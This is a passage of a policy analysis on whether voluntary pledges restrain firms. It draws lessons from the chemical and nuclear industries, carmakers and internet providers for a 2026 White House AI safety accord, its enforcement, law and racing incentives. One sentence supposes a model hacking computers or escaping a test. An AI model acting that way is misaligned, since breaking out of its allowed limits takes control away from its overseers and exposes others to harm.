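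From 2005, the association required members to have an outside body certify that they followed the programme. This should have solved the problem of detecting breaches. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

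These two results matter for the accord because outside auditors are its only independent check. Certification may have failed because the codes described procedures, and an auditor can truthfully certify a plant's procedures while its emissions rise. The same could happen when an auditor confirms that an AI company's controls operate "as intended". Certification may also have failed because members still faced little penalty for a bad audit.

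### The nuclear industry's institute

American nuclear utilities created a much more intrusive scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rees judges INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest history of the institute. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities.

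INPO's inspectors can closely observe how a plant operates. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. The team includes reactor operators and other specialists on loan from rival utilities, who know from their own plants where people cut corners. The team watches crews handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. In 2006, utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments.

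Each inspection ends with a rating from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin has shrunk substantially. INPO gives the rating privately to the utility's chief executive and doesn't publish it. But for the chief executives' annual workshop in 1983, INPO prepared a set of indicators for every plant, including a judgment of its overall performance. By Rees's account, INPO's president came to show the assembled chief executives each utility's latest rating by name. An executive whose plant had scored a 5 therefore faced peers whose own plants might have to close if that plant had an accident.

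Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to heed INPO. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have told INPO to let it read the inspection reports. If a utility ignores INPO's warnings, INPO can go to the utility's board and eventually suspend its membership. A suspended utility would struggle to get insurance and so to keep its reactors running. As of its 2007 report, INPO had never suspended a member, which may mean that the threat was enough or that INPO was reluctant to use it.

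INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and add that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the agency. INPO rarely does this because its inspections depend on candour, and plant staff would say less to inspectors who routinely reported to the government.

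Reactors have become far more reliable since INPO began work. In the early 1980s, the typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running constantly, and shut down automatically in an emergency six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no emergency shutdowns. These figures, which INPO compiled, don't show how much of the improvement it caused. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and a utility earns more from a reactor that keeps running. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but not in the nuclear industry, because every operator joined INPO. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution.

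### Peach Bottom

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO's pressures worked together, though slowly. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential letter about the plant to a committee of directors at Philadelphia Electric, the utility that ran it. One of the utility's senior executives forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988), and it is now in the public record. It describes more than three years of trouble at the plant.

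| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO's inspectors find declining performance and tell the utility's two top executives |
| January 1986 | Pate writes that the plant's standards are "unacceptably low"; INPO gives it the lowest rating, 5 |
| November 1986 | INPO reports some improvement and raises the rating to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators slept on shift |
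| September 1987 | INPO's inspectors find many of the same problems and return the rating to 5 |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the directors |

INPO criticised the plant privately for 27 months but failed to fix it. The government had no more success. In June 1986, the NRC penalised the utility for a string of operators' errors and complained of "a generally complacent attitude" among the staff. Pate wrote in his letter that executives grew defensive when they heard bad news. In late 1987, the utility's chief operating officer strongly resisted letting INPO see the results of the company's own investigation, and gave way only after a long telephone call.

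INPO's inspectors had also missed the worst problem, which was that operators were sleeping on duty, though they knew that supervision was weak. Six engineers from General Electric discovered the sleeping. The utility had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside each shift and make the operators more professional. They told the plant's management, without result, and then went to the NRC. Interviews later revealed at least one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights. A team that visits for a couple of weeks sees operators on their best behaviour, whereas the engineers worked every shift and saw how they normally behaved.

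After the plant closed, INPO pushed the utility to do more than reopening required. Pate told the directors in August 1987 that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the underlying problems lay at headquarters and would be slow to change. In his January letter he called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody in the corporate organisation seemed to have been held accountable for it. INPO had kept its earlier warnings private, but Pate asked the utility to send copies of this letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC's chairman, all of whom could penalise the utility for ignoring INPO.

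Austin sent Pate's letter to the NRC with a covering letter saying that it raised no new substantive issues, but that management accepted full responsibility. The company was looking outside for a senior executive to run its nuclear business and had already hired 29 outsiders. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the utility was also under pressure from the closed plant's daily losses and the NRC's rejection of its first account of what had gone wrong. The case does show that peer pressure alone achieved little in the first two years. It worked better after the government closed the plant, when INPO's expertise helped to settle what had to change.

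### How far AI developers resemble nuclear utilities

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission asked whether oil companies could copy INPO. Two objections to the idea also apply well to AI. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that only 26 utilities ran America's reactors, at 66 sites, whereas the oil industry had many more companies using more varied technology, much of it secret. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* said that collective action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities.

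| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 | Six signatories and a few others |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Fairly strong |
| Competition between members | Weak | Intense |
| Trade secrets | Few | Many, and valuable |
| Inspectors on loan from other firms | Yes | No |
| Jointly owned insurer that reads inspection reports | Yes | No |
| Government licence needed to operate | Yes | No |

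There are no more AI developers than there were nuclear utilities, so the developers can easily keep track of each other. They also share a reputation to some extent. The commission warned that the oil industry's reputation depended on its "lowest-performing members", and the AI companies' security breaches over the summer suggest something similar. But AI companies have distinct public images, and one that presents itself as the careful developer may gain customers when a careless rival has an accident, which a nuclear utility could hardly expect.

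Competition is the largest difference. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility in Georgia took no customers from Philadelphia Electric when Peach Bottom closed. The Georgia utility's engineers could walk through Peach Bottom without learning anything they could use against its owner, and INPO's rules forbade using what they learned for commercial advantage. By contrast, an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would probably leave with ideas worth a great deal of money, even after a sincere promise to forget them.

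Competition gives AI companies a motive to watch each other and expose lapses. But people discount an accusation from a competitor, and the accused company can respond with one of its own. INPO's criticism carried weight partly because the critics gained nothing if the plant stayed shut. A company that criticizes rivals for profit also has no reason to report lapses it shares with them.

The lack of a licensing requirement for AI also matters. When INPO warned a utility, the utility knew that the NRC might act next, because the NRC could order a plant such as Peach Bottom to close. No general law requires an American AI company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

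### Who could enforce the accord

Measured against what a peer sanction needs, the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

The signatories can't see much of each other's conduct, because each company's internal team, outside auditor and directors' committee all report within the company. The six have agreed to meet regularly, and these meetings could become something like INPO's workshop if each company brought its auditor's findings to compare, but the accord doesn't require that. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If their definitions differ, even a full exchange of audit reports would not show which company was the most careless.

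The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) observed that the accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord doesn't appoint a joint body to decide whether a signatory has broken its word. The Frontier Model Forum could perhaps take on that role, but no account of the accord describes it as having the power to inspect or expel anyone. Nvidia could impose the heaviest penalty by delaying a company's chips, but it would give up a large sale and might also face an antitrust case if the other signatories had agreed to the punishment.

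Trump's remark is most persuasive about whether firms have a reason to act. If one company's model did serious harm, the others could lose customers and face new laws, so they might well press a careless rival in private. But chemical companies had just as good a reason after Bhopal, and it did not make members any cleaner than non-members.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two of the signatories let outsiders see more of their work than the accord asks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

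OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
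| Who inspects | Six METR staff, plus evaluators with less access | Four organisations | INPO's staff and people on loan from other utilities |
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | INPO |
| Who learns the findings | The public, after any redactions | The public, after any redactions or delay | The utility, its insurer and sometimes the NRC |
| Cost of a bad report | Embarrassment | Embarrassment | Pressure from other chief executives, the insurer and possibly the NRC |

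These arrangements help most with the first requirement, detecting a breach. People who work inside a company for months can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, as the General Electric engineers did at Peach Bottom. The arrangements also avoid the problem of trade secrets better than INPO's method would, because METR doesn't sell models and so can't use what it learns to improve a competing product.

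Redactions matter more in AI assessments than in the nuclear industry. INPO can keep its reports secret because an insurer reads them and a regulator can step in. An AI assessor has neither, so publication is nearly the only way its findings can have consequences for a company. Delays can matter as much as redactions when a company releases a new model every few months, because a warning that arrives after a release can't affect the decision to go ahead.

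Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiner, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors. Those assessors can only report what they find, while a bank examiner's employer can order the bank to change its conduct. Neither company's arrangement gives the other signatories a part in the inspection or a way to respond to it, so both are closer to a company inviting scrutiny than to companies policing each other.

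## What the threat of law adds to a pledge

The nuclear utilities' institute was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, whereas no agency was prepared to enforce the chemical makers' codes. A government that wants firms to keep a pledge might therefore benefit from a *background threat*, the prospect that it will legislate or punish if the pledge fails. The White House accord states no penalty for breaking it, so such a threat could provide one.

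### How much a threat can buy

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a government that offers a polluting firm a pledge while a law is in prospect. Suppose that signing removes that prospect. Write *q* for the probability that the law would otherwise pass, *L* for what it would cost the firm and *K* for the cost of the pledge. A firm that looks only to its own interest signs when

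*K* ≤ *q* × *L*.

If a law would cost a firm $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm will accept a pledge that costs up to $30 million. If the chance is 5%, the limit falls to $5 million.

A firm can often reach a goal more cheaply by its own methods than by a legislator's, and the firm and the legislator bargain over the saving. Suppose a law would achieve 100 units of protection at a cost of $1 million each, while the firm could supply each unit for $600,000 under a pledge. If the chance of a law is 30%, the possible results are as follows.

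| | Units of protection | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 100 | $100 million |
| Average result of waiting to see if it passes | 30 | $30 million |
| Pledge on the firm's terms | 30 | $18 million |
| Pledge on the government's terms | 50 | $30 million |

The government would refuse fewer than 30 units, since it could expect 30 on average by pursuing the law. The firm would refuse to supply more than 50, because they would cost it more than the threat does. Segerson and Miceli found that the result depends on the size of the threat and on which side has the bargaining power. Letting industry write the text can therefore leave a government with less protection even when the threat stays the same.

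The inequality explains why a firm signs, but the threat of law gives the firm a reason to comply only if the threat continues after signing and depends on what firms do. If breaking the pledge raises the chance of a law that would cost the firm $100 million from 5% to 15%, the firm will spend up to $10 million to comply. If the chance is 40% whatever the firm does, the threat gives it no reason to comply, even though the law is much more likely. And when a law would cover a whole industry, each firm may free-ride, relying on its rivals' compliance to prevent the law.

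### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the threat of law as coming from people harmed by pollution, who must spend time and money organising before they can get a law passed. Firms can forestall the campaign by cleaning up just enough that organising is not worth the effort.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 20. If the firms voluntarily provide 31 of that benefit, the law would add only 19, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 31, slightly more than the 30 it would have after paying for a campaign, and the firms avoid the stricter law. Both sides gain, provided the firms keep their promises. But if a campaign would cost 40, the firms need to provide only 11 to prevent it. The public therefore gets weaker pledges on problems that are harder to organise around.

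Maxwell and colleagues also compared toxic emissions across American states. They treated a larger membership in conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation, and found that firms cut emissions more in states with more members. Firms in those states could also have been responding to protests or customers' preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a possible law.

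*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, models organisations such as stock exchanges, which police their own members for fraud. In the model, an industry body behaves much as a firm does. A body that serves its members investigates them less often than customers would want. If the government can also investigate, the body does so more often, but only enough to keep the government out.

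For example, an industry body might check 5% of its members' deals if left alone, while the government would intervene if it checked less than 20%. The body then checks 20% and the government checks none, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the industry polices itself without government pressure. If the government would tolerate 8%, the body checks only 8%. By this reasoning, if the White House handed enforcement of the accord to the Frontier Model Forum, the Forum would be about as strict as officials were visibly prepared to be themselves.

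### Joining under threat and following through

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for facilities that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when facilities that committed to this kind of self-policing went on to improve their compliance. They used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act.

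Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record were much less likely to follow through, even though a government would most like to reform these.

The result on explicit threats seems to contradict the models, in which a bigger threat always gets more from firms. Separating joining from following through resolves part of the conflict. In an earlier study of the same policy, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures. Threats bring firms in, as the models predict, but firms that join under threat may do less afterwards.

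Invented numbers show how both findings can hold:

| | Firms that join, out of 100 | Firms that follow through | Share of joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit threat | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Explicit threat | 60 | 30 | 50% |

The threat of law lowers the share of signatories that follow through on a pledge but doubles the number of firms that improve. A researcher who studied only the signatories would therefore conclude that the threat had failed.

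The remaining disagreement is about why firms that join under threat do worse. Short and Toffel argue that coercion can undermine a firm's sense of obligation. Another explanation is that threats bring in reluctant firms that would never have volunteered. A government should ask firms to join before threatening them if coercion weakens willing firms' sense of obligation, but it loses nothing by threatening every firm if threats only add reluctant ones.

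Short and Toffel's study provides no evidence that pledges work without law behind them. The Clean Air Act bound every facility in the study, and an inspector who found a violation could seek a penalty whether or not anyone had mentioned a penalty beforehand. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

### The carmakers' promise

In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The European Union's goal was 120 grams. The Commission said it would propose a law if the carmakers missed their target.

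New cars sold in the EU averaged about 186 grams in 1995 and about 154 in 2008, so the carmakers delivered 32 of the promised 46 grams, or roughly 70%. The pledge may not have caused all of that improvement. Diesel cars, which use less fuel per kilometre, rose from under a quarter of new sales to about half, partly because many countries taxed diesel fuel lightly. The carmakers blamed the shortfall on buyers who wanted larger cars and on safety rules that made cars heavier.

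The promise was collective, with no public target for each company. A carmaker that fell behind did not clearly break its word and could hope the others would bring the average down.

The Commission announced in early 2007 that it would legislate, and the EU adopted a regulation in 2009. The regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, gave each manufacturer its own target and charged for every gram above that target. From 2019 the charge was €95 per gram for each car sold. A company that sold a million cars averaging 5 grams over its target would owe €475 million.

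By 2015 the official average was just under 120 grams. It had fallen by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by almost 5 grams a year after that. But carmakers had also become better at passing the laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported in *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. Much of the apparent gain from the law therefore occurred only in the test results.

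The EU carried out its threat to legislate, but no carmaker faced a charge until 2012, fourteen years after the promise. Managers give little weight to a cost that their successors will pay.

### The Internet Watch Foundation

British internet providers faced a much more immediate threat. In August 1996, London's Metropolitan Police sent them a list of more than 130 newsgroups, or online discussion boards, that they believed carried illegal pornography, much of it involving children. The police asked the providers to remove such groups and indicated that they might otherwise enforce the law. By the end of September, the providers' trade bodies had agreed on a plan with the police and the government, and the industry set up the Internet Watch Foundation that autumn. The foundation takes reports from the public, judges whether an image is illegal and tells the British provider hosting it to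 remove it.

By the foundation's count, Britain hosted 18% of the world's known online child abuse material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1% since 2003. Some of the material moved abroad, so the figures are better evidence of British providers' compliance than of how much of the material people could still find.

A second threat concerned foreign sites. BT, the largest provider, began blocking those on the foundation's list in 2004. Two years later, a Home Office minister told the other providers to do the same by the end of 2007 or be required to by law. By 2009 the blocking covered more than 98% of home broadband connections, and the government dropped its plan to legislate, although a few small providers still refused to block the sites.

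Internet providers and carmakers both worked through a joint body and faced a legal threat, but the providers complied far more fully. Distributing the images was already a crime in 1996, so the police didn't have to wait for Parliament. Each provider risked prosecution for its own conduct rather than being judged on an industry average. The foundation also told each provider exactly what to remove. Removing it cost little and lost a provider few customers it wanted to keep, whereas carmakers had to redesign their products and persuade people to buy them.

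The accord's promise to stop models from hacking resembles both cases. Breaking into computers is already a crime, but the American statute generally requires intent, so a developer who accidentally lets a model escape a test may not have committed one. Preventing an escape may also mean delaying a product worth billions.

### The threat behind the accord

The accord refers to law in one sentence. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes it as saying that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations. The sentence doesn't include a date or specify what failure would trigger legislation.

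The threat is also only to make the same four steps compulsory. In Segerson and Miceli's model, *L* then equals *K*, and no firm would pay the full cost for certain to avoid a chance of paying it. If a threat of law moved the companies to sign, the threatened law must have been tougher than that.

That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a tougher bill, which Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

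| | Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Government access before release | None in the four layers | At least 45 days |
| Reports of incidents to government | None in the four layers | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

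The blocked request is weak evidence of how likely a law was, because a single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent. Warner told the Senate that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was working on a bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. He objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

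Two weeks earlier, the threat of legislation had looked more serious. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would also give AI companies a legal duty of care. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

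Prospects for legislation then worsened. In mid-September, the Senate blocked another safety measure, a Republican's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Early on 29 September, before the White House lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. The accord can't have caused that stall, since nobody had signed it yet.

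President Trump weakened the threat of law further. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that earlier in the month he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". According to Basu, he promised on the morning of the 29th not to "stifle" the technology, so the executives could have known about the promise before their lunch. A president can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) reports that the executive order he signed that day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

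House Speaker Mike Johnson then responded to calls for a law by praising the industry's "statement of principles", and he did not commit to any legislation, Roll Call reported. This fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which a pledge works by making a law seem less necessary. But Johnson might have taken much the same position on legislation without a pledge.

A faint threat can still matter if the law would be very expensive. If waiting 45 days to release a model cost a company $2 billion, even a 5% chance of such a law would justify a pledge costing $100 million. Warner's bill would probably cost less, since a developer could finish other preparations while the board examined its model. But an auditor and a board committee probably cost a large company much less than $100 million. So the weak threat in September may still have had some influence, though it could not have supported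 demanding terms.

Some companies wanted regulation, so they had nothing to gain by signing a pledge to avoid it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives' increasingly urgent warnings were meeting resistance in Washington.

The administration can also threaten developers with export controls, which need no vote in Congress. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call the controls that removed two Anthropic models from the market a "kill switch" and complain that officials can use them without clear rules. Few penalties would hurt a developer more. But a threat encourages compliance only if complying makes the penalty less likely, and nobody in government has announced that missing one of the accord's deadlines would lead to export controls.

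The 2023 pledge had a firmer threat of law behind it. The Biden-Harris Administration promised an executive order in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet announcing the pledge. The order followed in October 2023 and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

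Nobody seems to have tested whether compliance fell once that reversal removed the threat. Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 signatories, stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the order was revoked. Scoring the same companies again by the same method would provide that test. Newer state laws and changes in the companies' businesses would complicate the comparison, but it would still give more direct evidence on AI than studies of factories do.

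### How a pledge gains legal force

Breaking a voluntary pledge can have legal consequences for a company that signed it. The EU designed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to work this way. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on their developers, and the code describes one way to fulfil those duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply broadly, while the safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which might pose large-scale risks.

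More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, though xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta was still bound by the law, but it had to show by other means that it met its duties and could expect more questions from the Commission.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets the Commission take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

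A company that stays out of the EU code is still bound by the duties it covers, but loses the easiest way to prove that it has met them. In September 2026, by contrast, a company could avoid the White House accord's duties altogether by not signing, at least under federal law. This probably does more than any difference in the drafters' standing to explain why Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies and many others, which also answers some of the worry about firms drafting their own terms.

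California gave legal force to a different promise, the safety frameworks that companies had agreed to at Seoul. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord. The law requires developers to publish a framework and follow it if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

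The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with their own frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

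Unlike the Seoul pledge, SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its published framework, but the company still chooses most of what the framework contains. That could tempt its lawyers to remove any promise precise enough for a court to enforce. The requirement to explain changes would reveal such removals but not prevent them. A $1 million penalty is small compared with the value of releasing a leading model a week early, unless the attorney general can count many violations.

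State law has also begun to require part of what companies pledged in the accord. Beier and MacCarthy report that Illinois, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, has enacted the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models. A company covered by that law will have to pay for an audit whatever it promised Trump, so the accord's third layer will add less as the Illinois requirement takes effect. They add that a bipartisan draft bill in the House would require such audits nationally.

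Congress could also remove these state duties. The draft that Stan described would override state AI laws, and Cruz told the Senate that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of them. A federal law that replaced state rules would be less of a threat to companies. If it cost a company $100 million but freed it from state rules that cost $70 million, the net cost would be $30 million. A 30% chance of such a law would then justify spending up to $9 million on a pledge to avert it, instead of $30 million.

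### Promises to the public and the law of deception

Laws against deception can apply to a pledge even when no AI statute mentions it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission has used this power for decades against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, although no general federal law required most of them to make those promises.

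The FTC generally responds to a company's first deception by obtaining an order to stop, and it can seek heavy fines if the company violates that order. Meta agreed to its $5 billion settlement in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order that had arisen from broken privacy promises. An AI company that misled customers about the accord for the first time might therefore face legal action, bad publicity and years of supervision, but not a fine on that scale.

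State law can reach statements that look less like advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the plaintiff accused Nike of misleading the public about working conditions in its suppliers' factories through press releases and letters responding to critics. The California Supreme Court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, which the state's false advertising laws cover. Nike later settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false. California voters have since limited private suits to people who have lost money or property, but the attorney general can still sue without showing such a loss.

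Courts are much less willing to punish broad statements of good intentions than false statements of fact. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code expresses aspirations. Courts would probably treat a promise to develop AI "responsibly" the same way. They would not treat a statement that an independent auditor had tested a company's controls in January that way, because they could check whether the test happened.

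The accord's signatories will therefore take on more legal risk when they report progress than they did when they signed. A company that announces an auditor's findings makes a claim that a customer, an investor or an attorney general could prove false. Saying nothing is safer, and the accord requires no public report. Federal enforcement would also be politically awkward, because the chairman of the FTC helps to lead the task force carrying out the accord and would have to accuse a company whose signature the president had celebrated. State officials have less reason to hesitate. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has already asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

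## Whether pledges hold when breaking them wins an advantage

Peers and laws can raise the cost of breaking a pledge, but competition determines how much a firm gains by breaking it.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two AI developers have pledged to test every new model for a month before releasing it. A firm's profit in each round of competition depends on what both firms do.

| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
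|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the pledge | 10 | 2 |
| Firm breaks the pledge | 14 | 6 |

A firm earns 4 more by breaking the pledge, whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival keeps the pledge, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival breaks it. If both firms break the pledge for this reason, each earns 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing the pledge doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change these payoffs.

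A penalty helps if the breaker's expected loss from it is more than 4. If outsiders detect one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 16, which is more than the breaker's entire profit for the round.

Firms that expect to keep competing can also punish each other without a regulator. Suppose each firm keeps the pledge until the other breaks it, and then breaks it for good. Write *w* for how much the next round's profit counts compared with this round's. A firm that breaks the pledge gains 4 now and loses 4 in every later round, when it earns 6 instead of 10. Keeping the pledge pays when

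4*w* + 4*w*² + 4*w*³ + … ≥ 4,

which is true when *w* is at least 0.5. The next round has to count for at least half as much as this one.

A patient firm might have a *w* of 0.9, well above what the pledge needs to hold. But a rival can only retaliate if there is a next round. If there is a 20% chance that one firm gains an insurmountable lead before then, *w* falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the chance is 50%, *w* falls to 0.45 and the pledge fails, even though the penalty and the gain from a single breach have not changed.

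Slow detection makes the pledge weaker still. If a firm can break the pledge for two rounds before its rival notices, *w* has to be at least 0.71, so a pledge between firms with a weight of 0.72 barely holds. The example also assumes that a breach doesn't affect who wins. A firm has more reason to skip the tests if doing so makes it more likely to win outright.

If executives believe that someone will soon win, that belief can undermine a pledge even if it is wrong. On the day of the accord, President Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies that see their own rivalry this way have little reason to fear later retaliation for breaking a pledge.

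### When a disaster would hurt both firms

The example leaves out the danger the pledge is supposed to prevent. Suppose a breach by either firm creates a risk of disaster with an expected loss of 5 for each firm.

| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the pledge | 10 | −3 |
| Firm breaks the pledge | 9 | 1 |

Now a firm does best by doing whatever its rival does. It keeps the pledge if it is at least 80% sure that the rival will too, and otherwise breaks it. The firms can keep the pledge without a penalty, but only if they trust each other.

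An intermediary could be very useful here. If a firm thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will keep the pledge, and a call from a respected chief executive raises that to 85%, the call changes the firm's decision. The same call would not change it in the original example, because there the firm gained more by breaking the pledge even when its rival was certain to keep it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An executive risks little by saying this on stage, so the exchange is only weak evidence of what either company would do.

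In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without a government. They modelled two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

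In the simplest version of their model, the annual risk of disaster is constant while technology is ahead of safety research. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and by 5% if both stay level with safety research. Both firms then prefer the slower pace if racing carries more than a 5% annual chance of disaster, because the extra growth doesn't make up for the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh found that firms always race when the risk is low, and that racing stops being stable when the risk is high. At risk levels in between, either racing or slowing down can persist. Two firms can then keep racing even though both would rather slow down, because neither expects the other to.

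Their results also depend on what firms can see. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, a firm that stops can't start again. Fudenberg and Koh also allowed for the possibility that a rival would never stop. When firms thought this likely enough, they always raced until disaster struck.

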